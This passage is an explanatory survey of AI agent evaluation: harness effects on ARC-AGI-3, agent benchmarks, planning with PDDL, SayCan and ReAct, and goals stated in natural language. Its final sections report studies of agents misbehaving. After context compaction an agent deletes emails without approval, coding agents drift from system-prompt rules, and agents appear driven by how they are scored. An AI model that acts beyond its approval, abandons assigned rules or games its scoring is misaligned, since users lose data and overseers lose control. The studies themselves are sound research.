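With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain there probably comes from better handling of the conversation's history. In the Standard harness, "none" scores twice as high as "low". This may be because the model, without private reasoning, reasons more in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

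Neither harness gave Astra a tool for playing the games. The two differed in what the model could remember, so the result supports the argument's first premise (that what a system can complete depends on what surrounds the model) more than the second.

OpenAI had already made a similar case for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retained reasoning and compaction raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI argued that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation and that these settings match how it trains and deploys its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

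Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. The Provider Adapter score is the better guide for someone choosing a product, who wants to know how well it works as sold, but comparing models requires the same harness for each. News outlets, including TNW, had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large rise. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in the spring, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the later model 30.16% in July. A better harness cannot explain gains this large, because the models being compared had the same minimal interface.

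ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, though it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It called Astra's results a major milestone. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way for longer.

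It did not conclude that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with, and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. Astra used fewer moves than people but cost far more. Spread over 55 games, the 99.9% run comes to about $342 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

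### Real services, screens and long jobs

Tests on ordinary software are better evidence of how far tools extend a system's scope in practice. MCP-Atlas, which Bandi and colleagues introduced in 2026, has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. The requests don't name the tools, so the model has to find the right ones among similar alternatives and combine several calls. When the benchmark appeared, the best models passed more than half the tasks. The grade depends on the facts in the final answer, so the test is more informative about finding and combining information than about making changes safely.

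OSWorld tests an agent's on-screen work by giving it a desktop with ordinary applications, and a program checks the state of the computer afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0. This score counts the parts of a task that the agent got right, so an assistant that moved the appointment but never wrote to Maya would still earn some credit.

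That average score of 72.6% is consistent with very different numbers of finished tasks. Astra could have completed 72.6% of the tasks and made no progress on the rest, or completed almost none and done about three quarters of each. For a hypothetical case between the two, suppose every task has five parts and the agent gets each part right with probability 0.726, independently of the others. It would finish only 0.726⁵, or about 20%, of the tasks. For a user who needs the whole job done, the rate of full completion is the relevant figure.

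METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. Skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks while METR records their times, and then the model attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to the human's time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

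METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed, as of May 2026, a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because few of them are that long, so the figure shows only that the model has reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure.

A 50% horizon is also a lenient standard. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds. The tasks are mostly software work that a program can grade, so a longer horizon is evidence of greater depth in one area. It doesn't show that the model could do 16 hours of other kinds of work, such as organising a house move.

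### Reliability over many steps

Tools make longer jobs possible, and longer jobs offer more chances to fail. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The share of jobs an agent completes depends on whether its errors are independent. An agent that misreads one request in a hundred and gets every step of that job wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes, has 99% accuracy per step and completes 99% of its jobs. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in every 100-step job has the same accuracy per step but completes none. Real agents fall between these extremes. Xu and colleagues note that early wrong decisions accumulate when an agent works through a task in a single sequence, since later steps build on earlier ones.

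The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance of completing n steps becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

where p is the probability of getting a step right. Anand and Chattaraj measured how often models that had called a trap tool went on to call a correct one. The rate was 82% for Claude Opus 4.8, 34% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, although Opus fell into so few traps that its figure comes from only 11 cases. Using these rates for r, with p = 0.99, gives a rough idea of the effect:

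| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 18% | 44% |
| 34% | 52% |
| 82% | 84% |

These are not predictions for the three models, because switching to the right tool doesn't always save the task and other kinds of error may be harder to notice. But they show why an agent with an ordinary error rate can sometimes finish a long job. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it can leave at most about one error unrepaired in every 950 steps. Some errors can't be repaired, such as a mistaken text that Maya has already read, so a harness helps most by checking such steps before the agent takes them.

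A system can also succeed at a task once and fail when it tries the same task again. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^k, with τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

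where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For an agent with 6 successes in 8 trials, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. For the same agent, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of its eight trials include a success.

Suppose two assistants each handle 80% of a practice's requests correctly. The first has an 80% chance of success with every request, while the second always succeeds with four kinds of request and always fails with a fifth, equally common kind. The chance that an assistant handles a randomly chosen request correctly in all eight of eight attempts, called pass^8, is 0.8⁸, or 17%, for the first and 80% for the second. The practice could use the second assistant without much supervision once the receptionist had learned which requests to handle herself.

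## Plans written in natural language

The dentist request is a single sentence, and the assistant has to work out the order of the steps. It has to find a free time before it can move the appointment, and it should move the appointment before it texts Maya. This is planning, which researchers studied for decades before language models existed. Their definition is stricter than the everyday one, so a list of steps can look sensible and still not count as a plan.

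### States, actions and a goal

A planning problem has five parts, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write as

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A is the set of actions.
- γ gives the state that follows when an agent takes an action in a given state. If γ gives no result, the action is not applicable in that state.
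- s₀ is the starting state.
- G is the set of states that satisfy the goal.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if each action is applicable when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a state in G. A program called a validator can check both properties one action at a time, without information about how the plan was produced. A problem is solvable if it has at least one valid plan.

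### One delivery, written twice

Suppose a van has to leave its garage, collect a parcel from a warehouse and take it to a dental practice. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The first part of a PDDL description, the domain, defines the types of object and the available actions. The second part lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

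```lisp
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types van parcel place)
  (:predicates
    (van-at ?v - van ?p - place)
    (parcel-at ?x - parcel ?p - place)
    (in ?x - parcel ?v - van)
    (road ?a - place ?b - place))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?v - van ?a - place ?b - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?a) (road ?a ?b))
    :effect (and (van-at ?v ?b) (not (van-at ?v ?a))))
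  (:action load
    :parameters (?x - parcel ?v - van ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?p) (parcel-at ?x ?p))
    :effect (and (in ?x ?v) (not (parcel-at ?x ?p))))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?x - parcel ?v - van ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (van-at ?v ?p) (in ?x ?v))
    :effect (and (parcel-at ?x ?p) (not (in ?x ?v)))))

(define (problem one-parcel)
  (:domain delivery)
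  (:objects van1 - van parcel1 - parcel
            garage warehouse practice - place)
  (:init (van-at van1 garage) (parcel-at parcel1 warehouse)
         (road garage warehouse) (road warehouse practice))
  (:goal (parcel-at parcel1 practice)))
```

A word that starts with a question mark stands for any object of the stated type. An action's precondition is what must be true beforehand, and its effect is what changes. The shortest valid plan has four actions:

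```text
(drive van1 garage warehouse)
(load parcel1 van1 warehouse)
(drive van1 warehouse practice)
(unload parcel1 van1 practice)
```

In plain English, the request might be "The van's in the garage. Could you pick up the crowns from the warehouse and get them to the practice before it closes? They're fragile." A plan in English might be "Drive to the warehouse, collect the parcel and take it to the practice."

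PDDL makes a plan easy to check. If someone deletes the `load` step, a validator stops at `unload`, because the parcel isn't in the van. PDDL also lets a planner, a program that finds plans, search the possible states. The van can be in three places and the parcel in four (the same three or the van), which gives 12 states, six of them reachable from the start. In one of those six, the van has driven on to the practice without the parcel and can never go back for it, because the description lists each road in one direction only.

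The PDDL version leaves out the closing time and the fragile crowns, so a plan that handles the parcel roughly and delivers it after closing is still valid. Extensions of PDDL can express times and quantities, but a person has to define every condition that matters, much as programmers had to write a task environment for the General Problem Solver.

The English version includes both conditions without defining anything, and a language model can draw on what people have written about handling fragile goods. But the plan leaves out the roads, and it has no unloading step, which a human driver would take for granted but a robot might not. A validator can't check the plan until someone translates it into a formal notation, and the translation may introduce mistakes.

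### SayCan: what would help and what the robot can do

A language model's plan can be sensible and still be useless to the machine that has to carry it out. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of a kitchen robot whose user has spilled a drink. The model might suggest a vacuum cleaner when the robot doesn't have one. Their system, SayCan, restricted the model to the robot's own skills, which were short actions such as "find a sponge". It gave each skill a score:

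score = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description ℓ as the next step for instruction i. The second is a separate network's estimate c of the probability that the robot will complete the skill from the current state s. That network learned from the robot's successes and failures.

With invented numbers, the first choice after the spill might look like this:

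| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the sponge", but the robot is not near one yet. SayCan chooses "find a sponge" instead. After the robot does it, the program adds that step to the text and scores the skills again. With the sponge in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. The process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

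Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged that it chose the right steps for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the second factor, the robot chose the right steps for 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions that began with the job partly done, although there were only 11 of these.

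On long instructions, SayCan most often failed by stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also received no report when a skill failed, so the only sign of a failure was a change in the estimated chances of success at the next step.

### ReAct: thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts the results of actions into the text that the model continues. The model writes a thought and then an action, and the program adds the result as an observation. Formally, *ReAct* enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A thought is an action from L that changes nothing in the outside world but becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

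In the delivery problem, the model might write that the parcel is probably in the warehouse and then drive there. If it observes that the warehouse is locked and that a notice gives the keyholder's number, it can change the plan in its next thought. The loop in a present-day harness has the same structure.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household tasks such as examining a paper under a desk lamp. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, two worked examples per prompt and tried six versions of the prompt. PaLM solved 71% of 134 games with the best prompt that included thoughts, compared with 45% with the best prompt that included only actions. With thoughts, it solved an average of 57% across the six prompts. Without thoughts, it often failed to divide the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the game. When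 the thoughts only restated the situation and what remained to be done, the best result was 53%.

The method worked less well for answering questions from Wikipedia. On one test it scored 27.4%, against 29.4% for a chain of thought without searching. Searching kept the model closer to the facts. In a sample of failures, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of those without search and none of those with it. But the model made more reasoning errors when it searched, such as getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

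*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems. It found that small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could spoil the results. This challenges the claim that alternating thoughts and actions improves planning, but not the scores themselves. The objection applies mainly to prompting by example, whereas developers now train models on whole sequences of reasoning and tool calls.

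### How agents keep a plan

For a long job, an agent often writes a task list first and updates it as it works. Halfway through the dentist request, the list could be:

```text
[done]     Find Thursday's appointment
[done]     Get the practice's free times for next week
[dropped]  Move it to Tuesday at 15:00 (slot taken)
[now]      Ask the user about Thursday at 09:30
[next]     Move the appointment
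[next]     Text Maya the new time
```

This list is text in the context, which the harness doesn't run, so it can affect the agent's behaviour only by changing what the model predicts next. A recent copy of the list may help most in a long job, when the original request is many thousands of tokens back.

The agent wrote the fourth line when it revised the plan after a result. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes one procedure for revising plans. The model first divides the task into subgoals, then chooses the clicks and typing for each one. After each attempt, the agent makes another language model call to judge whether it has achieved the subgoal. If several attempts fail, the agent either keeps the completed part of the plan and writes new steps from there, or discards the whole plan and starts again.

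Agents can also keep the plan in their notes files. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried an elaborate version of this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The model kept separate files for unexplored states, visited states, dead ends and possible answers. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no better than with an ordinary chain of thought. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so stronger models might benefit more. Most failures were wrong or incomplete answers, such as partial lists of the possible actions. The researchers suggest that keeping these records may overburden models of this size.

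The wording of an item on the list matters much more when the main agent hands it to a helper with an empty context window. "Find a free afternoon next week" is enough for an agent that has read the whole conversation. A helper that has read only those six words would not know that Maya can drive only on Tuesdays, and could suggest a Wednesday.

### The case that language models cannot plan

Much of the early enthusiasm about planning came from everyday tasks, such as making coffee, that are described many times in the training data. Valmeekam (2022), in *PlanBench*, objected that success on such tasks doesn't show whether a model is planning or retrieving a familiar procedure. PlanBench instead used problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. One of its domains is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a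 time. Even the best models of the time did poorly at producing plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues summarise this early work as finding that models' plans looked plausible but failed validation, especially when researchers disguised the names of objects and actions.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that many claims about planning confuse approximate knowledge about plans with the ability to produce an executable plan. For example, a model may have learned that vans need loading before they leave, but still send a van down a road that doesn't exist. They also cite evidence that models are poor at checking their own plans.

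The LLM-Modulo proposal pairs a language model with outside verifiers. The model proposes a plan, a verifier tests it against a formal description of the problem, and the model tries again if the plan fails. A sound verifier never accepts an invalid plan, so any plan that passes is valid according to the description. The description can still be wrong, for example if it includes a road that closed last week.

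Later results showed that verifiers helped and that models were also improving without them. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% to 12% of problems on its own and about 43% with LLM-Modulo, according to earlier work cited in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026). *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 competition problems in PDDL. The two best, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, each solved 63.4%. They did well at stacking blocks and running lifts, but badly when a robot had to mix drinks or tidy a house. Goebel and Zips could not tell how much of the success came from solutions in the training data.

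### 360 new problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can plan. The researchers generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools and one attempt per problem, and the validator VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

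Many of the problems were far larger than those in earlier tests. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and some had plans of more than 1,000 steps.

The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. In the delivery problem, `drive` might become `xk4q`, so knowing about vans and roads would no longer help. A classical planner uses names only as labels, so its results stay the same.

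| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, and a different choice of domains could have reversed the result. In Blocksworld and three domains about sandwiches, floor tiles and spanners, the model solved 148 problems and the planner 103. In the other four, which involve lifts, planetary rovers, Sokoban and delivery vehicles, the planner solved 131 and the model 97. The improvement since GPT-3.5, which scored zero, is much too large for the choice of domains to explain.

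Scrambling the names does not fully rule out memory, because a model may still recognise a domain from its structure. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly identified four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, floor tiles, Sokoban and delivery vehicles) but never the other four. Scrambling reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, scrambling should have done more damage in the domains it didn't recognise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recall may have helped in the recognised domains but cannot account for the whole result.

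Recognising a domain can help a model even when the specific problem is new. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This well-known method needs almost no search and always produces a valid plan, though often a longer one than necessary.

The models also used far more computation than the planners, which ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. When names were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

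A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid, which is why Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to check the plans, or that it will find a plan when one exists. Their test accepted valid plans of any length. Classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

### One step and the whole map

A single score for planning can hide that models are good at some parts of it and bad at others. Huang and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds about PDDL problems. The delivery problem can illustrate the difference they found.

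Some questions concern one step, such as which actions are possible when the van is in the garage. The only possible action is driving to the warehouse. Other questions concern the whole set of reachable states, such as whether the van can ever be in the garage while the parcel is at the practice. It can't, because no road leads back. Another example is what must be true at some point in every valid plan, which is that the parcel is in the van.

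The researchers compared several statistical models of the answers. The one they preferred gives each system two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.29, and perfecting the first part raises it only to 0.30. Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning and the second structural enumeration. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second.

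A further experiment suggests that the second ability depends partly on having an accurate list of reachable states. On questions about which states are reachable, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% with a chain of thought. Its score rose to 70.0% when the researchers supplied a complete list of those states. It fell to 35.4% when the model had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because of errors in how the program described or searched the problem.

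This is compatible with Gemini's success in the competition domains. Finding one valid plan, for example by first putting all the blocks on the table, can be much easier than working out every reachable state. Huang and colleagues also tested no leading commercial model, and much larger models may be better at working out every reachable state.

### From a plan to clicks

Most agents work with software that has no PDDL description. Aghzal and colleagues used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. They compared plans by GPT-5 nano, a small model, with plans based on experts' annotations.

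The plain-language plans exactly matched 60.6% of the human steps, and plans in a PDDL-style notation matched 67.7%. The paper's text describes these as shares of the model's steps, but under its definitions they are shares of the human steps. Of the model's steps, 70.6% in plain language and 84.6% in PDDL corresponded to something in the human plan. The plain-language plans omitted only 4.2% of the human steps but split 29.5% into smaller ones, and averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 in the human plans. The formal notation seems to have reduced unnecessary steps, but no validator could check the PDDL-style plans because nobody had written down how the websites work.

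Even with the human plans, the agent completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the links it made up did not work. Allowing it to revise the plan once raised its success rate but made the plans less like the human ones, so similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of whether a plan will work. All these results depend on GPT-5 nano's judgments, including whether the tasks were complete, and people checked only a subset.

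Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoided that dependence by describing 50 problems in English and using a hidden PDDL version to determine what was possible. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted through tools and could check the state at any time, but any inapplicable action ended the attempt. The best configuration solved 77.5% of the 40 solvable problems by planning in advance and 40.0% by acting through tools.

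An agent that acts should never have to do worse than a model that only writes a plan in advance, because it can read the whole problem, write the same plan and then carry it out. The researchers show that their limit on the number of calls left room for this, but the agents mostly started acting without first writing a plan. They checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and inapplicable actions caused 84% of their failures. Neither a memory for past errors nor a second model call to criticise each proposed action helped.

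The systems were worst at recognising that a problem had no solution, which they did in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). An assistant with the same weakness might keep trying to book an appointment at a practice that has closed for good.

These results provide little evidence about the strongest current models. The researchers chose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which had been trained for long reasoning, because ReAct and similar methods were designed for such models. They also ended an attempt at the first inapplicable action, whereas the usual practice is to return an error message. They acknowledge that a more forgiving rule would favour the acting agents.

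### Different tasks and different meanings

Some of the results conflict because the tasks differed. Monti and colleagues found that reasoning models, including GPT-5, became unreliable on Sokoban problems that needed more than about 25 moves, even though each problem was a straight corridor with one box. Yet GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of Corrêa and colleagues' lift problems. The corridor was a row of text characters, so the model had to count the squares exactly, and Monti and colleagues suspect that miscounting caused many of the failures. The lift problem was written in PDDL, which gives every location a name that the model can follow from one step to the next. More experiments can settle such disagreements, for example by giving the same model the same corridor as text characters and in PDDL.

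The remaining disagreements depend on what counts as planning, so no experiment can settle them. For Corrêa and colleagues, a system can plan if it finds valid plans for new problems. By that standard, the best language models can now plan in these eight domains. Kambhampati and colleagues say that the models cannot plan "themselves", and they want a guarantee that a plan is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro offers no such guarantee, but neither does a human dispatcher. The two papers disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. For example, a delivery company that used Gemini to write its plans and VAL to reject the invalid ones would be using a simple form of LLM-Modulo.

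In a broader sense, planning includes checking what has happened, changing the plan when needed and giving up when the goal is impossible. The competition problems do not test this, because nothing unexpected happens while the plan is carried out. The dentist request does require it, because another patient may take the Tuesday slot while the assistant is asking the user about it. There is also no PDDL file describing the practice, so a validator cannot check the plan.

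## Goals stated in words and the reasoning that serves them

A validator can check a plan only against a defined goal. The rules of chess determine AlphaZero's score for every finished game, but the dentist's assistant receives its goal as a sentence and has to work out what counts as success.

A programmer could turn the request into a score:

score = 1 if the appointment is between 12 and 16 October and a message has gone to Maya, and 0 otherwise

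A program can compute this easily. But an assistant that booked a slot during the user's flight on Monday and sent Maya a blank message would get the maximum score. The programmer could add checks for flights and blank messages, but each check excludes only a bad result that somebody has thought of. The sentence is far less exact than the score, yet almost any reader would know that the user doesn't want to miss a flight.

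### What the request leaves unsaid

Some of the missing information, such as which appointment the user means and how to reach Maya, is in the user's records. The assistant has to ask about or guess the user's preferences, such as whether an early morning is acceptable or another dentist will do.

There are also conditions that hardly anyone would think to mention. The assistant should keep the old slot until it has secured the new one. It should not tell Maya what the treatment is for or cancel a stranger's appointment to make room. A language model can supply many of these conditions because its training text has many examples of people making and changing arrangements.

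The purpose of the message is harder to infer. If Maya is driving, the new time has to suit her, so the assistant should check with her before moving the appointment. If she only wants to know the new time, it can tell her afterwards. Both readings fit the sentence, so the agent pursues a goal that the model has partly constructed, and another model might construct a different one from the same words.

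### Goals that resist a formal statement

One way to make a goal stated in words precise is to have a model translate it into a formal goal for a planner. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, September 2026) tested this on 90 goals written by employees of a planning company. Most of the writers had never used PDDL and had not seen the formal descriptions. Some goals came from planning competitions, and others were instructions for testing video games. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the PDDL domain provided.

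Each model received the domain, a list of objects and the sentence, and had to write the PDDL goal or explain why it couldn't. The six models, all from 2025, were right 92% to 96% of the time. An earlier prompt had produced many formal goals for sentences that had no valid translation, so the researchers added a list of reasons why a translation might be impossible. With the final prompt, each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. This mistake is serious because a planner can then find a valid plan for something the user never asked for.

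Many of the testers' sentences concern more than the final state, or things missing from the domain:

| What the tester wanted | Why the given PDDL domain could not express it |
|---|---|
| Go through a portal | The domain has no portals |
| Eliminate two opponents within ten seconds | The final state does not record how long it took |
| Verify that a player without ammunition can't shoot | The goal is that something is impossible |
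| Check that a rifleman wins half of his fights with other riflemen | The claim concerns many fights, not one result |
| Build an army of five tanks | "Tank" could refer to several kinds of unit |

A programmer could fix the first problem by adding portals to the domain, and a version of PDDL that supports time could handle the second. The tester has to resolve the last one, because no notation can determine which tanks they meant.

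A translation that is correct by Balyo and colleagues' standard may still omit part of what the writer wanted. They count as translatable a sentence that asks the player to collect 40,000 resources "as fast as possible". A goal clause can require 40,000 resources, but it leaves out the speed. They also count a sentence that tells one player to build a rocket launcher and a radar, then describes the aim as producing a pulse tank. A colleague would probably ask which the tester wanted.

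### Where an agent's goal resides

An agent that works from sentences could get its goal from the user's words, from the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions), or from tendencies it learned in training. Researchers can separate these sources by removing one or by making them conflict.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent, built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, that had to review an inbox and suggest deletions but not act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing while that instruction was in its context. After the harness compacted the transcript into a summary, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13. The agent's restraint therefore depended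 largely on having the instruction in its context, but the instruction did not guarantee it.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. In a simulated investment fund, the agent received a system prompt to maximise profits, then a user message to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. The models received the same instructions, so the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them.

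An agent can also pick up goals from its own past actions. In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profits to emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the old instruction was no longer in their context. The version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched.

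Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, looked for tendencies that training had left in coding agents. They gave the agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a system-prompt rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments arguing for the opposite value. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. It drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

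This asymmetry suggests that the model had a preference for security before it read either text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the comments for security may have been more persuasive, and a careful engineer might hesitate to skip a security check after a colleague's warning. The preferences also varied by model. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when the comments argued that private data would be useful. Separately, METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation seemed driven mainly by an interest in how they were scored.

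### How an agent loses its goal over a long task

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal as it works. The investment simulation makes it measurable because the stocks that serve one goal work against the other. Menon and colleagues calculate

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the system prompt's goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total budget. An agent with 75% of its budget in the right stocks and 25% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.25. The scale runs from 0 for full adherence to 1 for the opposite goal.

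Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced the simulation and tested four models from 2024. All of them drifted in some conditions. Telling an agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly, so a goal's wording matters as well as its presence. Drift was worse when the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary aim and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary aim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

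The researchers tested whether the agents drifted because the goal was too far back in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless sentences, the agents increasingly failed to act on their goal. This suggests the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

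The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But many of them drifted when they continued a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. In the longest version of the test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell their old holdings. A harness that uses a cheap model for the early steps and a stronger one for the rest could pass the cheap model's mistakes to the stronger one in the same way.

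On long jobs, each summary of the transcript can also drop part of the goal. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The instructions contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

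| Summary in the run | Average number of the three rules missing |
|---|---|
| First | 0.92 |
| Tenth | 1.93 |
| Fifteenth | 2.41 |
| Thirtieth | 2.65 |

The agents lost these rules even though the summary prompt asked them to keep constraints. Once one summary drops a rule, the next has nothing to copy it from. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so part of the increase in the table may reflect which models were still running late in the sequence.

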